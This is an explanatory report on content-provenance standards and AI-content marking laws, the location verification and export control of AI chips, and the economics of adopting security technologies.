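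A broader defence is that open standards take time. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, argues that cooperation across industries is slower than ordinary product development but necessary for adoption. The history of HTTPS supports this. It passed half of desktop page loads about 22 years after Netscape introduced it, and C2PA is only five years old. But HTTPS protected a page as soon as one site and one browser supported it, whereas a credential has to pass through several companies' software before a viewer benefits.

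Platforms can also label content that has no provenance record. In 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling some realistic AI videos whose creators had not disclosed the use of AI, according to *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026). This avoids relying on credentials that can be lost, but software that guesses from the picture alone can be wrong, and *The Washington Post* described such detectors as unreliable.

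### Apple's Reference Image

Apple has built a separate system for photographs, Reference Image, which it introduced on 15 September as a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). It signs pictures earlier than other cameras do and relies less on the phone's ordinary software.

When a photographer uses the mode, the camera sensor restarts in a special state and signs the pixels immediately after capture. Raw pixels need a lot of processing before they look like a photograph, so the phone sends the signed pixels, or "secure digital negative," to Private Cloud Compute, which processes data on Apple's servers without letting Apple see it. The servers develop the picture, and the result gets an Apple signature.

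The phone also collects evidence of when the photographer took the picture. It requests a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and another after the shot. If the last timestamp before the shot was from 14:00 and the next is from 14:08, the photographer must have taken the picture between those times, even if someone set the phone's clock to the wrong time.

Apple makes two main criticisms of systems based on C2PA. Cameras that use them sign a picture only after processing it, so an attacker who controls the camera's software can replace the picture before it is signed. Later editing adds more chances for failures that the viewer cannot detect. Its second criticism is that credentials can endanger photographers by linking a picture to a person or device. Apple says outsiders cannot tell whether the same iPhone took two reference images.

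The first criticism is valid but limited. A C2PA record shows who signed each edit, so a viewer can reject an unknown signer, but it cannot reveal that a trusted signer's software was compromised. Newspapers will still need to crop and brighten images, so signing at the sensor does not remove the need to connect the published version to the original.

Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) also objected that the iPhone, like other signing cameras, will sign a photograph of a fake, such as one on a screen, and that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud working as Apple describes. 9to5Mac found in a test version that the mode was off by default, and that Apple could revoke earlier pictures if it believed someone had tampered with the sensor.

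A second system gives websites and fact-checkers another format to support. The March audit showed how much two versions of one standard and an older kind of metadata could affect labels. But Apple controls the sensor, the phone and the servers, so it can release a complete system without waiting for a coalition to agree. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple as a SynthID partner, so the company has not stayed out of shared systems altogether.

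### Marking duties in Europe and California

Until 2026 most companies marked AI content voluntarily. The European Union and California now require it, with duties that begin at different times.

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: new generators must mark their output. California: large generators must add hidden marks and offer a free detector |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: generators already on the market before August must also mark their output |
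| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must detect and show provenance data, and sites that host generators must not knowingly offer ones that break the marking rules |
| 2 February 2027 | EU: companies that signed the code of practice must make their detectors work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of new cameras and phones must build in provenance data |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Companies that provide generators must add machine-readable marks to text, images, audio and video. Organisations that use generators must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The EU granted the extra months for older generators in an amendment published only nine days before the August deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI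 has been published*, 2026). A company that fails to mark its output can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

A voluntary code on how to comply asks companies to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, offer free detection and avoid deliberately removing marks from content that users put into their systems. The code never names C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says it is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. This gives C2PA nearly official status in Europe.

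About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to European Commission (2026). The Commission's list did not include xAI or the image generator Midjourney. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law, and they have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

The law requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. IPTC believes no existing technique meets all four conditions. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that common European standards for marking and detection were still unfinished when the marking duty took effect in December. It also says that Poland's enforcement office, which opened on 28 October, was the first in the EU to be fully set up. Fines for poor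 marking are therefore unlikely to come quickly.

Article 50 applies to companies that provide or use generators, so it does not require a social network that only hosts other people's pictures to preserve their credentials.

The first duties under California's AI Transparency Act apply to generators with more than a million monthly users (Morgan Lewis, 2026). From January, platforms with more than 2 million users must show people whether provenance data identifies a file as AI-generated or altered. They must also keep the data and let people inspect or download it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). All eight platforms in *The Washington Post*'s test would have to handle the Sora video differently.

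The platform duty in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* covers data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials should qualify, but a company could argue that Apple's private format does not.

The 2028 rule requires cameras and phones to record the manufacturer, the model and the time by default, while giving users a choice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for capture-device manufacturers*. Apple's current mode probably wouldn't comply, because photographers have to turn it on. The rule covers only new products, so older cameras will keep producing unsigned pictures for years, just as old televisions would have ignored the broadcast flag.

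Penalties in California are $5,000 per violation, and only public authorities can sue. Some advertisements now also need labels in India, China and New York, as well as the EU, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

### Risks to photographers and their sources

The human rights group WITNESS, which supports transparency rules for AI, warns that provenance systems could expose the people who take pictures. Its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes imagined scenarios. In one, which Masnick (2026) quotes at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name and email address. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films a confrontation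 between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

C2PA does not require anyone's name, and in the scenario an optional extension adds it. The standard also lets people redact assertions. These options are less useful to a filmmaker who does not know the record exists, and they do not prevent a government from making names compulsory. A state could require journalists to register before their work could have valid credentials, without changing the standard.

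Removing the name may not be enough either. If an activist publishes photographs for months, an investigator could combine their times, locations and device details to work out her movements, even if no single file identifies her. Checking a picture can also leave a record of who looked at it.

Regulators have responded to some of these privacy concerns. In April, WITNESS (2026) complained that the draft European code discussed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, which most companies were likely to use. The final code encourages companies to leave sensitive information out of signed metadata, or to keep it separate from the AI mark if a user asks to include it. Because this is voluntary, privacy will still depend heavily on each product's default settings. California's camera rule calls for the model and time, though not a name, and an investigator could combine those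 two details with others.

Apple's design gives photographers more protection against this kind of matching. But they must trust one company's servers, and an ordinary picture from the same phone may still contain location data.

### Fakes from unmarked tools

Someone who wants to deceive can use a generator that adds no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that OpenAI's marks cover only OpenAI's products. Some companies publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, and a user with modest skills can often delete the step that adds the watermark. If most honest users mark their AI pictures and most dishonest users do not, labels could make the deceptive ones look more believable. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist cited by IPTC, warns that incomplete labelling may affect trust in unexpected ways.

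One reply is that many people who mislead others will not go to that trouble. They use a popular app because it is convenient, and a mark can get them caught or at least inform people who see the picture later. This is plausible, but the audits do not test it, because Indicator posted marked content without trying to evade detection.

From January, California bars sites that host generators for download from knowingly offering ones that fail to add the required marks, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). This would make such generators harder to find, but it cannot remove copies people have already downloaded or control every site abroad. WITNESS had also asked for stronger requirements on downloadable models in the European code.

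The other approach is to sign genuine pictures instead of relying on forgers to identify themselves. 小寺 describes this as a reversal in C2PA's purpose, from exposing fakes to proving that footage is real. Apple's system has the same purpose.

A missing signature is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures are signed. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake, and no fake has a valid camera credential. If only two of the genuine pictures are signed, 998 pictures have no signature and about 10% of those are fake, which is roughly the same share as among all 1,000. If 810 of the genuine pictures are signed, only 190 pictures have no signature and 53% of those are fake, so a missing signature is a good reason to investigate.

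Parents who filtered the web in the 1990s faced the same difficulty with unlabelled pages. But a photographer's signature can support her disputed picture even if the other 999 pictures have none, provided the newspaper has kept the original file.

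## Verifying the location and use of AI chips

AI chips contain keys that can sign messages, much as the keys in cameras sign photographs. Some American legislators want to use these keys to find out where exported chips are. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

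The number of smuggled AI chips is uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed only a little over ten smuggling schemes, and nobody knows what share of the trade these represent. If the exposed schemes had moved 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 with half the trade hidden and 500,000 with 90% hidden.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a typical smuggling scheme. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia legally imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has too few resources to follow every shipment through distributors and resellers.

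A chip's location is the easiest thing to verify. Verifying what it is computing is harder, and building a chip that blocks prohibited uses is harder still.

| Proposal | Question it answers | What it needs | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Is the chip where its exporter says it is? | A key on the chip, trusted servers and some inspectors | Demonstrated, and partly in use |
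| Verification of computation | Is the chip doing work that breaks an agreed rule? | Monitoring that both sides trust and that keeps business secrets safe | Mostly at the design stage |
| Enforcement on the chip | Can the chip stop work that breaks the rule? | Tamper-resistant hardware and an agreement on who controls it | Mostly at the design stage |

### Timing a signed reply

The leading way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature.

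No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 300 km

A reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km from the server. Shenzhen, the Chinese city where vendors have openly sold restricted NVIDIA chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

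The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum and cables rarely run in a straight line. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the number also adds 150 km to the limit. Landmarks therefore need to be close to the data centres they check. Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must lie within the limit set by each of them.

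A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. A chip that replies in 20 milliseconds could be up to 3,000 km away, far enough to be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor on a congested network.

Without the signature, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Johor to respond to location checks in place of the missing chip. But someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, so Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead.

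More simply, smugglers can disconnect the chip from the internet. Suppose customers abroad have 100,000 chips, smugglers have taken 1,000 of them offline, and 3% of the remaining 99,000 don't respond because of repairs or network faults. The landmarks would get no reply from 3,970 chips, and only about a quarter of those would be smuggled. An investigator would still have clues, since it would stand out if a thousand chips from one buyer stopped responding in the same week. But someone would have to visit the site to learn what had happened.

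### CSET's comparison of methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, assessed the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips* in September 2026. CSET judged each method on whether others can verify its results, how accurate it is, how well it resists cheating and how easily regulators can repeat it.

CSET considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several electronic ways of estimating a chip's location. One uses satellite navigation, but the signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake. Another estimates a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and the timed reply, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

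CSET's researchers compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating how many diverted chips each would find for a given cost. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timed replies. This result holds across different price assumptions, but it depends on the simulations having covered a realistic range of conditions. Timed replies also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because one landmark can check many chips while an inspector has to travel to each site.

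CSET recommended using timed replies to generate leads and inspections to follow them up. Under its proposal, companies could at first choose any adequate method, and BIS would decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip company or its customer might have reasons to overlook a missing chip.

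CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published earlier by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic, putting the cost of setting up and maintaining a software-based system for several years at less than $1 million. But Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A smaller network around the most likely smuggling routes would cost less, and an early demonstration used rented cloud servers instead of new ones. Spread over a million chips, $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip per year. Inspections and follow-up investigations would add to this.

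CSET was less confident about the benefits. It expected location verification to help investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thought policymakers had paid too little attention to its shortcomings. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling it would deter is "unknowable".

The location check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Parts of Johor and Singapore are also less than 20 miles from each other, so the check could miss a chip moved across that border.

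The method also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without smuggling anything, and every chip would pass the location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection, that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It concludes that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but that does not rule out timed replies, which need only occasional checks.

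IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a check can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs. This standard is reasonable for export controls, which aim to reduce smuggling. It would be too low for a treaty limiting dangerous AI development, because a country might fear that its rival needs to cheat only once.

### The Chip Security Act

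Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. It would require companies to put a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips before exporting them. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

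The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows more time and flexibility than the earlier one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the two versions. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the committee's text at length. The last column of the table assumes the March version becomes law in December 2026.

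| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rules for reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms | Required if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

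These dates are upper limits, so the Commerce Department could act sooner. Rehman suspects that pressure from industry lengthened them.

The March version lets the Commerce Department choose timed replies but does not require them. The department could also accept periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest customer might have time to borrow the missing chips or move incriminating ones. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. If the department accepted these, exporters could comply without anyone independently checking where the chips were.

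In July 2026, supporters moved to add the bill and two other measures on chip exports to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. China's government objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

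*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the measures in the defense bill. The Chip Security Act was then close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet released the final text.

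Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a measure to that bill is an unusually good way to get it into law. Measures can still be dropped before the bill passes. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA is a member of the association. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

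Foster acknowledged that NVIDIA never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. He also has an interest in the bill passing. But other evidence supports him. Researchers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100, which the company announced in 2022. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that NVIDIA had already publicly acknowledged that it could develop a system to send limited data about a chip's location and configuration.

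AI Frontiers also quotes James Petrie, a compute security expert and former Intel firmware engineer, who thought NVIDIA could add the feature without much work. The chips already have the necessary hardware, so a firmware update (a change to the chip's built-in software) would be enough. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months.

The association's statement and Foster's account may both be partly right. NVIDIA may be able to add the feature to its newest chips even if smaller companies would struggle, and a successful demonstration on a few chips does not show how often a global system would raise false alarms. It was therefore fairer to call the feature "untested" than "infeasible", at least for the largest chip company.

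The industry has objections besides feasibility. In July 2025 the association and other trade groups wrote to the House committee that tracking could be too costly and fail to achieve its aims. Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports to American authorities. Chinese officials have questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips. Some buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei's chips were far behind NVIDIA's in 2025. The timed reply does not reveal what a chip is computing, but customers may still suspect that more intrusive features will follow.

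### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software

In 2025, without waiting for Congress, NVIDIA introduced tracking software that it first described as "opt-in". The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and open source. Besides verifying chips, it shows customers where their chips are around the world and monitors their condition (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A data centre company might therefore install it to find failing hardware even if it had no interest in export controls.

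NVIDIA gradually made the software less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Three days after the announcement, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to answer senators' questions about smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but at the hearing he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

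Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. NVIDIA has not said when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to customers who refuse. The software relies on signed reports from the chips, and NVIDIA supports these reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News. The demonstration on the older H100 suggests that not every possible location check is limited to these generations.

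The arrangement differs from CSET's recommendation in that customers produce the evidence with NVIDIA's software and no independent organisation runs the system. An honest cloud company has good reason to take part because it wants to keep buying chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. A shell company that plans to vanish after one delivery has no such reason. NVIDIA could refuse to sell it more chips, but the first shipment would already be gone.

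### Checking what a chip computes

Location checks cannot detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, so the United States has used rules to address remote access. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as part of rules meant to stop companies from evading the restrictions through data centres abroad. These rules depend on cloud companies knowing their customers. Chips that could prove what they had been used for would provide stronger evidence, and two countries could also use them to verify an agreement on AI development.

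James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a design of this kind in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would add a "guarantee processor" to an AI chip to monitor how the chip is used, and a secure enclosure to protect the chip and the processor against physical tampering. The design would be open source so that a suspicious government could inspect it, and its rules could be updated without replacing the hardware.

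Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model without first submitting it to a safety test. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second, so they would reach the limit in about 290 days. The guarantee processors would keep count and sign a report that the total had stayed below the limit. They would not need to reveal the model or its training data.

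In this example, each chip performs only a ten-thousandth of the work, so its own counter cannot show how large the training run is. The processors must also establish which chips are working together, which is harder than counting. A company could try to present one large run as twenty small ones, stop a run and continue it later on other chips, or describe training as ordinary use of a finished model. The rule has to cover all these cases, and the processors have to detect them without sending the company's secrets to a foreign inspector.

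Petrie and colleagues considered the design technically feasible but acknowledged remaining challenges. Unlike the location check, it would need new hardware. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. That is a reasonable minimum for building the processor into a chip, because it excludes the time rival countries would need to agree on the design and test one another's hardware.

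### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a verification scheme with six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The scheme is meant for rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, because small projects would be much harder to find.

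Separate devices have an advantage over a new chip because a country can attach them to chips it already owns. Each side could also build its own device or inspect the other's, instead of trusting a chip that a foreign company designed. One such device, placed on the cables between chips, could help show whether thousands of chips were working on the same training run.

The case for several layers is partly mathematical. If each of the six had a 50% chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, the chance that all six missed it would be

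0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.016

or 1.6%. But a country might run its forbidden project in a secret data centre with unmonitored chips. All three technical layers would then fail together, and the chance of missing the violation would rise to 12.5%. An inspector can monitor only chips that somebody has found, so verification of computation depends on first knowing where most of the chips are.

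Baker and colleagues thought that states could eventually verify compliance in this way, but many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. The layers that rely on people need less new technology, but a government can weaken them by intimidating potential whistleblowers or restricting what inspectors may ask.

### Chips that enforce a rule

The guarantee processor could also enforce the limit by stopping the training run when the count reached 10²⁶. This would remove the delay between detecting a violation and responding to it, which could help if developers might finish a dangerous model before diplomats met.

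Errors would also be more disruptive. A false alarm from a location check leads to an inspection, while one from an enforcing chip interrupts a customer's work. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly stopping, a cluster of 10,000 chips would average one such stop a day, and a single stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses all of them. The mechanism would therefore need to be far more reliable than a location check before companies accepted it.

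Someone must also decide what the chip enforces. Petrie and colleagues want updateable rules because AI changes so quickly that a fixed limit would soon be out of date. But whoever controls the updates could use them against competitors or foreign governments. This is the dispute over Microsoft's Palladium on a larger scale, with countries in the position PC owners were in. Requiring several governments to approve each update would reduce the risk of abuse, but any one of them could then block an update that the others considered urgent.

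The Chip Security Act avoids this dispute. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill cannot be read to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could degrade a chip's performance. This clause stops the government from using the Act to demand a kill switch but does not stop a company from installing one, so it is weaker than the explicit prohibition described by the fund, which supports the bill. A smuggled chip that fails its location check would keep working in any case.

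### How quickly new chips replace old ones

A mechanism that requires new hardware does nothing about the chips already in use. Their share of the world's computing power can still fall quickly, because companies are adding new chips so fast. Suppose all existing AI chips together provide 100 units of computing power on the day a rule takes effect, and none has the mechanism. If total computing power doubles every year, it reaches 200 units after one year and 400 after two. Chips without the mechanism still provide at most 100 units, which is

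100 ÷ 400 = 25%

of the total. The share would be lower if owners had retired some of their old chips. In general, if total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the share after t years is at most 1 ÷ gᵗ. The result depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Without the mechanism after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% |
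| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% |

The calculation starts when every new chip has the mechanism, not when a law passes. If a law gave companies a year to prepare and they kept selling ordinary chips during that year, the number of unequipped chips would grow to 200 units. Their share would not fall to 25% until three years after the law passed. If redesigning the chips took another two or three years, the share would reach that level even later.

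The old chips could also still be dangerous even as their share falls. They still provide 100 units of computing power, as much as the whole world had on the first day. Someone who gathered enough of them could repeat any training run that was possible then, and improved methods might let them train a better model with the same computing power. A limit on training would have to account for these chips as long as they worked.

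Firmware updates can add location verification to existing chips, which avoids some of this delay. But an update works only if the owner installs it, and buyers of smuggled chips have a strong incentive not to install them.

The least realistic assumption is that all new chips carry the mechanism. The Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export from the United States or transfer within and between foreign countries. It does not cover chips that stay in American data centres, or chips that Chinese companies design and make for their own market. If these exempt chips provided half of all new computing power, 150 of the 300 units added over two years would lack the mechanism. With the 100 old units, 250 of the 400 units would lack it, or 62.5%. That share would continue to fall but would never drop below half.

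Exempting American data centres matters little for export control, which aims to keep American chips out of China. An agreement to limit AI development would have to cover those data centres and Chinese chips too. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips the following year. As that production grew, a mechanism that only American companies install would cover a smaller share of the world's computing power, and the share would shrink faster if buyers chose Chinese chips to avoid being tracked.

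## What separates the adopted cases from the stalled ones

The engineers who design a security technology rarely decide whether it spreads. Shops, platforms, network operators and chip makers decide, and each weighs its own costs. Five questions describe their position:

1. Does the first adopter gain anything if nobody else adopts?
2. Does whoever pays for the technology also benefit from it?
3. Does it work without any action by ordinary users?
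4. Can one gatekeeper, such as a browser maker, refuse or penalise those who do not comply?
5. Does a law bind the parties that control deployment?

A "yes" to any of these questions should help adoption. The table gives rough answers for 19 technologies. "Spread" means only that many people or companies use the technology. Streaming copy control, for example, has spread but has not stopped piracy.

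| Technology | Gain alone | Payer benefits | No user action | Gatekeeper | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Yes | Partly | Yes | Later | No | Spread |
| Certificate Transparency | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Spread |
| Signed internet routes (RPKI) | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Spread |
| US chip cards after 2015 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Spread |
| DKIM email signatures | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Spread |
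| Streaming copy control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Spread |
| schema.org | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Spread |
| P3P privacy codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unenforced | Spread, often false |
| Global Privacy Control | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly spread |
| Do Not Track | No | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
| S/MIME and PGP | No | Partly | No | No | No | Stalled |
| SET card payments | No | No | No | Unused | No | Stalled |
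| SDMI music watermark | No | No | Yes | No | No | Stalled |
| Broadcast flag | No | No | Yes | No | Struck down | Stalled |
| Attestation on home PCs | No | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
| PICS content ratings | No | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
| PROV on the public web | No | No | Yes | No | No | Stalled |
| Sovrin | No | Partly | No | No | No | Stalled |
| DNSSEC | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Stalled |

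The gatekeeper column separates the two groups best. All seven technologies that clearly spread had at least a partial gatekeeper. Among the ten that stalled, only SET had a possible one, since Visa and MasterCard could have required it but did not. The seven that spread also required little or nothing of ordinary users, but so did four of those that stalled.

P3P is a warning about what the questions can explain. The incentives that spread its privacy codes also spread false ones.

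### Four matched pairs

Comparing technologies that do similar jobs tests each factor better. S/MIME and DKIM both sign email. S/MIME stalled even though, according to *Understand the importance of a key in crypto design*, people could get a free certificate from the company Thawte. Microsoft's Outlook Express could sign all outgoing mail at the tick of a box, and it automatically collected other people's keys from their signed mail. But the process of getting a certificate was still cumbersome. Microsoft had also assumed that each person would have one precious private key, so every use of it became a serious security decision.

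DKIM users never see a key, which suggests that requiring users to act hinders adoption. But DKIM also helped filter spam for the mail companies that paid for it, so we can't tell from DKIM's adoption which factor mattered more.

Streaming copy control spread and SDMI's watermark did not, because of a difference in what the copyright owners could withhold. User action cannot explain the outcome, since neither technology required listeners or viewers to do anything. A streaming service that refuses to protect films cannot get them from the studios. A maker of MP3 players did not need the record labels' permission, because its customers already owned CDs full of unprotected songs. A gatekeeper therefore needs to control something the other party cannot get elsewhere.

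Publishers can add schema.org labels or PROV records to a page without anyone's permission. Search engines reward schema.org labels with more noticeable links but offer no similar reward for PROV. Laboratories do use PROV in scientific computing, where they benefit from their own records. This strengthens the case that incentives affect adoption, because laboratories and web publishers have different incentives to use the same standard.

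HTTPS protects a page as soon as one site and one browser support it, but DNSSEC benefits users and site owners only once a whole chain of parties takes part. SC Magazine's *Trust net* lists these parties as the root of the domain name system, the operators of endings such as .com, the individual domains and the internet service providers. Some of them have little reason to take part. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) cites a study finding that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth that the operator of an ending needed. The study's author saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for these operators.

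HTTPS was useful on its own, but that was not enough to get it widely adopted. In 2006, there were fewer than 300,000 web server certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, which was more than encryption was worth to most site owners.

### The critical-mass model

Ozment and Schechter explained slow starts with a model in which a security technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In a simplified version, an adopter's net gain is

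net gain = s + bf − c

Here s is the benefit of adopting alone, b is the extra benefit if everyone else adopts, f is the share of people who have already adopted, and c is the cost. Adopting pays if the net gain is above zero, which happens when

f > (c − s) ÷ b

Suppose adopting costs 10 and its benefit rises in proportion to the share of people who have adopted, from 0 for a lone adopter to 40 when everyone has. The threshold is then 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. When 10% have adopted, a newcomer would gain only 4, less than the cost, so she stays out. When 40% have adopted, she would gain 16, so she joins and makes joining more attractive to the next person. Everyone would be better off by 30 if all adopted together, but nobody wants to adopt first because a lone adopter loses 10.

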